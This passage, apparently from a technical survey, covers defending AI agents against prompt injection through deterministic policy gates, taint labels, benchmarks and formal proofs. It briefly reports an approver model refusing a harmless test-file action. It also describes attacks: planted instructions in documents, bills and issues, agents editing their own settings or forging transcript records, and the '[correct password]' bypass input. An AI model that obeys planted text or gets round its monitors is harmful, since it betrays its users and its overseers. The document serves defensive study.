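Papers differ on what the trusted component includes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) lists five parts, none of which may use a language model: a parser for proposed actions, a policy engine, a component that assigns and checks labels, the adapters that turn approved actions into tool calls, and a log that nobody can rewrite. *APPA* adds the developer's description of each tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, like the earlier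 information-flow designs it builds on, assumes that the user, the planner model and the tools' code are trustworthy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, even includes the model's weights and its system prompt.

The lists differ partly because the systems guarantee different things. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams allows any post from a trusted context, so it relies on the planner model to pick the right channel. A gate that checked the recipients of every post would not rely on the planner for this.

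Most of the designs depend on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What breaks if it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy matches its author's intent | The monitor allows harmful actions or blocks useful ones | Have a program search for unexpected actions that the policy allows, and show them to the author |
| Labels are accurate | A stranger's text counts as trusted, or private data as public | Trace a sample of labelled items back to the people who wrote them |
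| Tool servers do what they declare | A server leaks data or returns false results after the monitor has approved the call | Give each server only the access it declares, and compare important results with a second source |
| The request comes from the user | A stranger's words carry the user's authority | Authenticate user messages and label pasted text separately |
| The agent cannot change the monitor's code, settings or records | A hijacked agent switches off a rule or forges an approval | Have the agent try to write each of these files in every permission mode |
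| The system beneath enforces its limits | Actions take effect without reaching the monitor | Try every path to the outside from within the sandbox, and keep the system updated |

### Checking a policy before using it

The first assumption is that the policy forbids every unsafe action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its monitor, FORGE, permits an unsafe action if the policy does.

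A policy can be wrong even if every line looks reasonable. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares an album through a web app and wants band members to be able to download the tracks. A developer could give each user a role and allow downloads to anyone whose role is "band member", but then members of every other band on the app could download the album too. The correct rule checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. Later automatic checks would use the same list of roles, so none of them could reveal the mistake. Someone has to notice it when reviewing the terms in which the policy is written.

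AutoCedar has a person or a model review such choices one at a time, before another model writes the policy in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. From the approved pieces, it calculates a floor F, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling C, the most that it may allow. If P is the set of requests that the finished policy permits, then P has to satisfy

F ⊆ P ⊆ C

A solver checks this for all possible requests instead of a sample. If the check fails, the solver returns a request that breaks one of the limits. For example, if the musician had forbidden downloads of embargoed tracks but the policy left this out, the solver could return a request by the album's producer to download one.

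Vatsa and colleagues compared the resulting policies with 200 independently prepared reference policies. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), up from 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Even with the solver and the reviews, 22 of AutoCedar's policies didn't match the reference. These were access rules for ordinary applications, so the rates may not apply to agents.

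FORGE's rules also have to cover what the agent did earlier. Its policies are in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One rule blocks leaks:

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

FORGE denies an action if the action sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted input (is "tainted"), and may carry sensitive data. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, opens a secret file and tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both the document and the secret file, so all three conditions hold and FORGE blocks it.

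Evaluating a Datalog policy always finishes and gives a single answer. Developers can also analyse the policy before using it. Palumbo and colleagues mention checking for contradictory or redundant rules and finding the conditions under which the policy would block a sensitive action. *Securing AI agents*, by FORGE's developers (writing as sasylabs), adds a comparison of two versions of a policy to find which decisions have changed. These analyses can be incomplete for policies with unrestricted recursion.

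A deny rule can fail to block an action when information is missing, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody has recorded that the secret file is sensitive, the HasSecret condition fails, and the email goes out unless the policy denies actions by default. A rule that denies a protected call unless an approval is on record fails safely, because losing the record blocks the call. A policy author can check what would happen if the fact behind each condition in a deny rule were missing.

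Palumbo and colleagues can also use a language model to translate written requirements into Datalog, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement has at least one rule, which can find omitted requirements, and that every rule has a basis in the requirements, which can find invented restrictions. Neither check helps if the original requirement was not what its author wanted.

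### Untrusted text in a private repository

GitHub's tool server labels every file in a private repository as trusted. When GitHub introduced this label, it explained that only collaborators can land changes in private repositories. The function that computes the label, documented on pkg.go.dev, takes only whether the repository is private as input, so it can't take into account who wrote the text.

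Suppose a developer copies an open-source library into a company's private repository, as programmers often do. GitHub's rules label the documentation in the library's public repository untrusted, but they label the identical text in the private copy trusted. If a contributor had hidden an instruction in the documentation, an agent that read the copy would still have a trusted context. Under Microsoft's rule for Teams, the agent could then post confidential text to any channel without confirmation. This hypothetical attack requires neither a dishonest collaborator nor a break-in at GitHub. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which a private repository contains an instruction for a coding agent to switch off a security test.

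The collaborator's identity is real in this example, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that authentication should not confer trust automatically, because it establishes where something came from and not whether it is safe. A company could mark folders of copied code, customer messages and imported documents as untrusted, but this would increase label creep, since a coding agent may need those folders for much of its work.

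The confidentiality label can also be too coarse. In the version that pkg.go.dev dates to May 2026, GitHub's label has only two possible values, "public" and "private". Two private repositories with different collaborators therefore get the same label, and a rule that compares only these labels could let an agent copy text from one to the other. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more precise method, in which data from a private repository carries a tag with the repository's name. An agent can read the data only if its own label already includes that tag.

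### Tools that do not behave as declared

SAMOS, the gateway that Ntousakis describes, relies on tools to behave correctly and not try to leak information, though Ntousakis acknowledges that tools can be malicious. Its case study, an attack through a public GitHub issue, does not test this assumption. According to the AI Incident Database, the attack works "even with fully trusted tools", because the planted text is in the issue and the tools only do what the agent asks. SAMOS could therefore block that attack and still fail against a malicious server.

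Suppose a server offers a tool for saving notes to a company's private wiki. The server's developer labels the tool as writing only to confidential destinations, so the SAMOS gateway allows a session that has read private files to use it. If the same developer wrote the server to also send them a copy of every note, the gateway cannot detect this, because it only controls the call to the server.

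A second kind of SAMOS annotation could limit the damage. It lists the network addresses, files, environment settings, programs and software libraries that a tool needs, and an administrator can turn the list into restrictions on the server's container. Ntousakis gives the example of a tool that adds numbers, which needs neither the network nor any files. The wiki tool does need the network, but its container could block every address except the wiki's. This restriction works less well for an email tool, which has to reach many recipients.

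A tool can also do harm by returning a false answer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool. An agent told not to release software before a certain date could be misled this way into releasing it early. SAMOS would not prevent this, because it tracks only confidentiality and a clock tool discloses nothing confidential. The harness can avoid the problem by supplying the time itself, but most tool results have no obvious second source.

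If servers label their own results, as in Microsoft's prototype, a dishonest server can also mark a planted instruction as trusted. To prevent this, an administrator could set a limit for each server and combine it with the server's label in the same way as when data mixes:

(min(i_server, i_limit), R_server ∩ R_limit)

The server could then make a label stricter but not looser. If a tool supplies no label, *APPA* marks the result "unknown" instead of assigning it a default level of trust.

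### Settings and saved sessions that the agent can change

Li and colleagues' October 2026 study of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also tested whether agents could change files that later control them. In bypass mode, all three agents could write their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the intermediate mode for edits. These results were the same in all five runs. The researchers showed that the agents could write the files, but not that the products then applied the changed settings.

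In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite the transcript, the saved record of a session. Gemini CLI prevented this, but only because a filter happened to block a feature of the shell command, so Li and colleagues do not count it as protection.

The harness loads the transcript when the user resumes a session. The researchers added a forged record in each product's own format, and all three products passed it to the model as a user message in all 24 runs. In all 18 control runs, the products ignored records in the wrong format. The products therefore checked each record's format but not its origin.

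A hijacked agent in bypass mode could gain the user's authority later by adding a forged user request to the transcript. When the user resumed the session, the model would receive the attacker's request as the user's own words. Separating the planner from untrusted text would not help if the planner received the transcript, because designs such as CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted.

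The study does not show how often such an attack would work. The forged records contained harmless text, and the researchers measured whether the products loaded it, not whether the model followed it. As in the study's other experiments, they used a single model and no interactive user. Forging a record requires permission to write to the user's files, which is why Li and colleagues do not call the behaviour an exploit. The resumed session did not inherit the permission mode, so a session that ran in bypass mode would not automatically resume in it.

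Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log outside the agent and verifying what a resumed session loads. For example, the harness could sign each user message with a secret key and reject messages without a valid signature. The agent's processes would have to be unable to access the key, or the agent could forge signed messages. A signature still would not show that the user wrote every word. If the user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the harness needs to label that part separately.

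Even a monitor with protected settings depends on the software beneath it. FORGE intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web libraries, but agent code can bypass it by opening a raw network connection. FORGE also has to record which events could have influenced an action. Including an unnecessary event may block a harmless action, but omitting a relevant one could hide the stranger's document from the policy. The developers distinguish between showing that every action reaches the monitor and showing that the monitor applies the policy correctly. A flaw in the operating system could undermine both guarantees.

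### Ordinary code or a second model as the monitor

A model used as a monitor can at least fail safely. Li and colleagues sent faulty replies to the approvers in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using five kinds of fault, including server errors and dropped connections. The approvers blocked the action in all 10 combinations of approver and fault. When the model was working, Codex CLI's approver allowed 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's allowed 14 of 15. The refused action involved a test file, and the approver labeled it "irreversible local destruction".

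However, both approvers read text that the agent controls. Each receives the action, and Codex CLI's also receives tool results and the agent's justification. Codex CLI also keeps the approver's verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not test whether text from the agent could get either approver to allow a harmful action, so they showed that the approvers are exposed to manipulation but not how often it would succeed. Ordinary code also reads text from the agent, such as the recipient of an email, but it checks the recipient against a list, so no wording can make it accept an address that isn't on the list.

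Checking actions with code is also faster and cheaper than using a model. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond in one set of tests. Each action that Li and colleagues sent to a model for approval used about 6,000 input tokens with Codex CLI and 30,000 to 180,000 with Claude Code.

A model can also perform badly if it lacks the facts on which a rule depends. DAPLab asked two leading models whether database queries broke the US limit on deducting business meals. In each setting, five of the ten queries broke the rule. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 achieved by rejecting every query. The models received the policy, the query and its results, but no record of which receipts had contributed to each deduction. DAPLab tested only one policy and is promoting its own alternative, so the result shows a poor use of models rather than how they perform in general.

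But fixed rules work poorly for decisions that depend on meaning. A list of permitted commands can't determine whether a user who asked to "clean up old branches" also meant the ones on the server, and a label can't show whether a reply to Marco mentions the sales figures. DAPLab's own policies can call a model to decide, for example, whether a receipt describes a meal. The database then supplies the record of where the data came from, and the model interprets the description.

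A safer way to use such a judgement is to let the model refuse actions but never permit them. FORGE makes this possible because a denial overrides any permission. If A is the set of actions that the fixed rules allow and M is the set that the model rejects, the agent can carry out only

A \ M ⊆ A

An attacker who fools the model can remove the protection it adds, but the fixed rules still apply. The model can also block legitimate actions, and an attacker might trigger this to disrupt the user's work.

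A rule that denies risky actions "unless the model considers them safe" is worded as a restriction, but it lets the model grant exceptions, which makes the model a trusted component. The approvers in Claude Code and Codex CLI are also trusted components, since their purpose is to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

### Is deterministic enforcement necessary and sufficient?

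Bhattarai and Vu argue that deterministic enforcement outside the model is both necessary and sufficient for authorization, which means preventing actions and data flows that the policy forbids. They say it is necessary because a model receives instructions and untrusted text in one stream. If the system tells them apart only by content, an attacker can imitate a genuine instruction. They conclude that for any such system, some text will deceive it "with non-zero probability", and that this also applies to a second model that reads the same stream.

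This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't indicate how likely a successful attack is. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that failed every other time. Whether a small failure rate is acceptable depends on the possible damage and on how often the attacker can try. In the tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models in bypass mode succeeded 0.09% of the time. If that rate applied to 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

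1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000 ≈ 59%

The figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and these attacks varied in strength. It supports Bhattarai and Vu's view that a low attack success rate is not very reassuring when one success can expose a password. The same rate might be good enough for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo.

Security comes from basing the decision on facts that the attacker cannot forge, such as an authenticated record of where the text came from, rather than from determinism. A model without randomness would give the same answer to the same text every time, but an attacker could still search for text that produces the wrong answer. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, a trusted component outside the model does verify the origin of each input.

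The sufficiency result concerns a gate that receives an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The proof shows that if the gate is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can make a denied action happen. This follows almost directly from the definition of the gate. Meeting the two conditions is harder, and they are much the same as the assumptions in the table.

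The claim covers only tools that the gate controls and channels that carry labels. In some of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the attacks that still succeeded went through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE was not checking. Labels must also stay accurate when data passes through a model, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls an open challenge. Designs such as FIDES avoid the problem by assuming that everything the model read affected its answer, but this causes label creep. Bhattarai and Vu also exclude harm from permitted actions, so a user who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

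They take most seriously the objection that nobody can write a gate that recognises every unsafe action. They reply that the gate only has to enforce the rules people specify, and that those rules should be cautious and allow explicit exceptions. That is a reasonable answer for authorization, but the guarantee still depends on people writing the right rules.

One of their sample rules shows how hard this is. It requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before reading anything confidential if its most recent input is untrusted. Suppose a web page tells the agent to open an ordinary internal document and then a confidential file. By the time the agent reaches the file, its most recent input is the internal document, so the rule no longer applies, even though the web page's text is still in the prompt. A gate that implements the rule perfectly will let the agent read the file without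 confirmation. Another sample rule would still stop the agent from emailing the contents.

FORGE's definition of "tainted" avoids this gap, because reading a trusted document afterwards does not remove the dependence on the web page. A developer could also find the mistake before deployment by searching for any sequence where a confidential read follows untrusted input without a confirmation in between.

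## Testing the gate: attacks stopped and tasks lost

A gate can perfectly enforce a faulty rule, such as the rule on confidential files that stopped applying once the agent had read an ordinary internal document. It can also have sound rules but miss an action that never reaches it, or stop every attack by refusing so much that the agent is useless. Different tests find these faults. Suppose a developer has built a gate for an agent that reads bills in an inbox and pays them. Five tests would cover most of what can go wrong. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort, because a gap in the gate would distort the results of the others.

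### Five tests in order

The developer can begin with a script that issues the tool calls in place of a model, as in Li and colleagues' scripted runs. For every path in the inventory, the script tries one action that the gate should allow and one that it should refuse. For the bill-paying agent, it would try to pay an unknown account through the payment tool, then through a shell command, a child process and a sub-agent. The developer should check the balance of a test account afterwards, since a tool's message may be wrong. The script should also crash the monitor in the middle of a call to confirm that the payment fails. These runs can reveal ways around the gate, but a pass covers only the paths on the developer's list and does not show that the rules are right.

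In a unit test, the developer gives the policy code a call with labels already attached and compares its decision with the intended one. The most useful tests cover awkward cases, such as a missing label or a recipient who appears only as a blind copy. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams would fail a test in which the member lookup wrongly returns an empty list, because it would allow the post. Rules that depend on earlier events need tests that run whole sequences of calls. A pass shows that the policy decides these cases correctly when the labels are correct, but the running system may still attach the wrong label, for example to outside text that someone has copied into a private repository.

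The next test adds the model and an attacker. Published attacks are useful for detecting when a software change has broken something, but an attacker who knows the defence can do better. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Testers should therefore know the gate's rules, see its refusals and have many attempts. They can also assume that the model has already been fooled, as Zhou and colleagues did. If an attack then fails, the gate stopped it, whereas in an ordinary run the model may have ignored the planted text. A pass shows that these testers did not find a way through in the time they had.

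The test should also include different kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine properties that affect which defences can work, including whether an attack is split across several texts, depends on a condition, or changes what the agent remembers. In one documented attack on the coding agent Devin, a web page contained an instruction to start a local web server that exposed the agent's files, and a second page contained an instruction to open that server to the internet. A filter that inspects each page separately could miss the combination. In another attack, a document about Albert Einstein made Microsoft 365 Copilot ask whether its summary had been helpful, and the user's answer caused it to store a malicious instruction. A test that ends with the session would miss the later effects of that instruction.

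A large benchmark doesn't necessarily cover these differences. LLMail-Inject, for example, has 208,095 unique attack texts but only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks by their properties. Each property has two possible values, so the 36 pairs of properties give 144 combinations of values. Nineteen of these appeared in none of the benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations involved rarer values, such as hidden text and attacks on memory.

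Fourth, the developer runs the same legitimate tasks with the same model, with and without the gate, and counts how many the agent completes. A monitor that refused everything would pass every attack test but fail this one. The developer should repeat the tasks with attacks present and record separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's, since an agent can pay a bill correctly and also pay the attacker. Results vary with the tasks, so a gate that works well for email may do badly in banking, where more of AgentDojo's tasks have steps that depend on a file's contents.

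Finally, the developer counts the approval prompts that people see, including those in sessions where the agent fails. The approval counts for FIDES and Prudentia left those sessions out. A low count means that the gate seldom interrupts people, but they may still answer the remaining prompts badly. To measure how well they answer, the developer has to insert some unsafe requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

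### How much forty cases can show

Chang and colleagues' experiment with generated attacks shows how much a result can depend on the choice of cases. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, which simulates email, calendar and file work, with one randomly chosen attack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, an inexpensive model they chose partly because it did so well on these cases. Without any defence, it completed all 40 tasks and resisted all 40 attacks. No attack succeeded with any of the defences either, so the original cases couldn't show which defences were effective.

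The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, rewrite the cases. Each new attack stayed on the subject of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of a tool call or reply without changing which tools the agent used. For example, text in an invoice might tell the agent to report a total of $50 instead of $500 if the user asked for a summary. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

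| Defence | Successful attacks out of 40 | Rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 17.5% | 7–33% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B, a different model trained to resist injections | 7 | 17.5% | 7–33% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task | 8 | 20% | 9–36% |
| DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text as safe or not | 3 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
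| PromptArmor, a language model that removes planted instructions | 3 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1–13% |

The cases target known weaknesses. MELON reruns the agent with the user's task masked, and a conditional instruction can stay inactive in that second run. The attacks also change only values, not the sequence of tool calls, so CaMeL must rely on its policies to stop them.

CaMeL has the lowest rate, with one successful attack, but the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. Even the difference between one and the seven without a defence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that treats the two sets of runs as independent.

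A result of zero is also weaker than it looks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that 40 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^40. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

so a defence that lets through one attack in fourteen could still pass with no failures about once in twenty tests. A common shortcut, three divided by the number of attempts, gives 7.5%. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a test needs about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the claim applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker who finds one text that works can use it repeatedly.

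The results for tasks lost are clearer. Under attack, the agent completed 11 of the 40 tasks with CaMeL (27.5%), 16 with DeBERTa (40%) and 36 with PromptArmor (90%). The difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor is far too large to be due to chance. PromptArmor allowed two more attacks than CaMeL and completed 25 more tasks. Many users would consider that a good trade if the agent's mistakes were easy to undo. However, Chang and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any particular defence. PromptArmor depends on a model recognising the planted text, so an attacker who could practise against it would probably succeed more often than three times in 40.

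### The same attacks on older and newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a larger test of CaMeL in teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator, then combined every user task with every attacker's goal in the same suite, which gave 949 cases for each model. They set no security policies, so only the separation between planner and untrusted text protected the agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how many harmless tasks the teams completed without CaMeL:

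| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models date from 2025, and the other two from 2026. CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1, but none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance. The 17.5% that Chang and colleagues measured on a newer model supports this warning. A developer who reads that a defence cut successful attacks from 36% to zero should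 therefore check which model was tested.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed barely a quarter of the users' tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

When each agent ran CaMeL separately, every attack that succeeded was a case of boundary laundering, and no attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. That result, zero successes in 949 cases, is statistically stronger than zero in 40, and the researchers put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%. But the cases combine only 97 user tasks with 35 attackers' goals, so they are less varied than 949 unrelated cases would be. Without policies, CaMeL also can't stop an attack that changes only the data in a planned call, which is how the attack in Chang and colleagues' experiment got past it. The lack of successes therefore suggests that few of AgentDojo's attacks work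 that way.

To measure the tasks lost, Peters-Gill and colleagues also used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, after removing 29 that no agent could complete as written, with a language model as judge. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two models, but these differences were within the margin of error. The loss tends to shrink as models improve, but a 13-point drop is still large for a team that needs the tasks completed.

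These numbers are hard to compare with those for other designs. The 75.7% completion rate for FIDES was measured with o4-mini, a 2025 model, and assumes a user who grants every request. For typed outlets, the closest result is Zhou and colleagues' test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the policies stopped every simulated hijacking but also blocked many legitimate tasks. The results for *Agent libOS* come from scripted tasks. A fair comparison would run all these designs with the same model, tasks and attacks.

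### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

An untested attack may succeed no matter how many others a developer tries. Dongol instead proves results about every attack that a formal model of an agent can express. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results.

The formal model has two agents that run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which something trusted fixes before either agent reads untrusted text. The first agent may obey planted instructions. The attacker decides which text it obeys and when, and each instruction it obeys produces one tool call, which can include anything in the agent's memory. The second agent, the reference agent from Dongol's comparison of approvals, uses untrusted text only as data.

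Suppose the first agent runs twice with the same planted text but different secrets, and the attacker receives different messages. The attacker can then tell the two secrets apart, which counts as a leak. Let L(X) be the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart through agent X, using any text they like. The agent is relatively secure if

L(agent) ⊆ L(reference)

This definition permits disclosures that belong to the task. If a user has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a planted instruction to send it gives the attacker nothing they couldn't get by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant sends the code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because the reference agent never sends it.

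*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* adds a similar test for actions, called relative integrity. For the bill-paying agent, let A(b) be the list of actions that the agent takes after reading bill b, and R(b) the list that the reference agent takes. For every bill b whose text changes what the agent does, there must be some bill b′ for which

A(b) = R(b′)

In other words, planted instructions must not make the agent do anything that an ordinary bill could not.

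An agent can pass the relative security test and fail the relative integrity test, or the reverse. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant include an image whose web address contained the user's data. Dongol's model of this attack fails relative security but passes relative integrity, because an honest email could have contained an image with the same address.

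Some unsafe designs pass both. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protect accounts with prompts that tell a model to grant access only to someone who gives a secret code. Dongol selected 77 defences that accepted their own code, refused a wrong guess, and had been sent the input "[correct password]". This input opened 43 of them. Dongol then imagined a private record behind each of the 43 accounts. Someone with the right code would also get the record, so each release looks legitimate on its own, but no single honest input opens all 43 accounts. Relative robustness, a stricter property, requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions, so it rejects this gate. Checking the code with ordinary software instead of the model fixes the problem.

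### Fences and call budgets

A fence removes every tool that a planted instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The tools come back only when the model starts a new session without that text. Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan or the attacker's text, if each obeyed instruction leads to one tool call and the attacker fixes the timing in advance. The later paper extends the result to relative integrity and robustness.

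The fence, which removes the agent's sending tool, has to take effect early. If the agent reads an email and looks up a secret before the fence takes effect, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret while it still has the tool. Putting the fence between reading the email and looking up the secret protects the secret but not what was already in the agent's memory. In a loop that handles one email after another, the fence also fails if the user's next message restores the sending tool while the old email is still in the prompt.

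A call budget limits how many times an agent can call a tool in each run, whereas Metere's budgets limit bits of information. Suppose an agent may send one message per run. If it sends that message before reading any email, the monitor blocks any message that a planted instruction later triggers. If it reads the email first, the instruction can cause it to send its only message to the attacker, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply.

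### When a bill makes the agent pay twice

One of AgentDojo's banking attacks is a bill that also tells the agent to pay the attacker. In Dongol's model of the task, the plan contains one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the bill. The hijacked agent pays the attacker first and then the bill. Relative security holds because these payments reveal no secret, but relative integrity fails because no bill can make the reference agent pay twice.

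Suppose the bill comes from Bob, who bills the user regularly, and the attacker is called Mallory. The table shows whom the agent pays if it obeys everything written on the bill. Dongol analysed the fence and the list of known payees for this task. The rows with a budget come from applying the definition above to the same bill.

| Policy | Honest bill | "Also pay Mallory" | "Pay Mallory instead" | "Pay Bob again" |
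|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Bob | Mallory and Bob | Mallory | Bob twice |
| fence on payments | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| budget of one payment | Bob | Mallory or Bob, whichever comes first | Mallory | Bob once |
| list of known payees | Bob | Bob | nobody | Bob twice |
| list and budget | Bob | Bob | nobody | Bob once |

The fence stops all three attacks, but the agent can no longer pay any bill it has read. It also doesn't restrict other tools unless the developer includes them, so the bill could still make the agent delete Bob's email.

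The budget prevents a double payment, but Mallory can still receive the single payment it allows. In AgentDojo's attack, Mallory's payment comes first, so the agent pays her and leaves Bob's bill unpaid. The payment to Mallory satisfies relative integrity, because that property measures only what planted instructions add to the attacker's power, and someone who can write an ordinary bill can already name her as the payee. A developer who proves relative integrity therefore still needs the list of payees to prevent this theft.

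Combining the list with the budget gives the best result in the table, as long as a refused payment does not use up the budget. Some attacks still get through, because a bill can overstate the amount or redirect the one permitted payment to a different biller on the list. The gate could prevent this by comparing the payee and amount with a trusted record, or by asking the user to approve the exact payment.

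### From a proof to a running agent

A proof about a formal model applies to a real agent only if the model matches the agent. The banking model, for example, leaves out the other tools in the suite. The proofs also assume that every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor. The scripted tests can check this assumption for the paths on the developer's list.

Another assumption is that the attacker can't see refusals. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and a planted instruction makes the agent try it. If the attacker can see the error message, they learn the setting even though the monitor blocked the call. The developer should check who can see each refusal.

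The proofs do not cover agents whose model chooses every call after reading the previous result, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. This excludes ordinary coding agents such as Codex. The proofs also do not show that an agent is useful. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so even a monitor that refuses everything counts as relatively secure.

A developer can use the definition of a leak to test any agent, including one without a fixed plan. The developer puts a made-up account number in the agent's files, plants an instruction to send it out, and records everything that leaves through the gate, then changes only the number and repeats the run. If what leaves through the gate changes with the number and the task doesn't explain the change, the gate has a leak. Because models vary from run to run, the developer should run the test several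 times with each number to separate a leak from ordinary variation.
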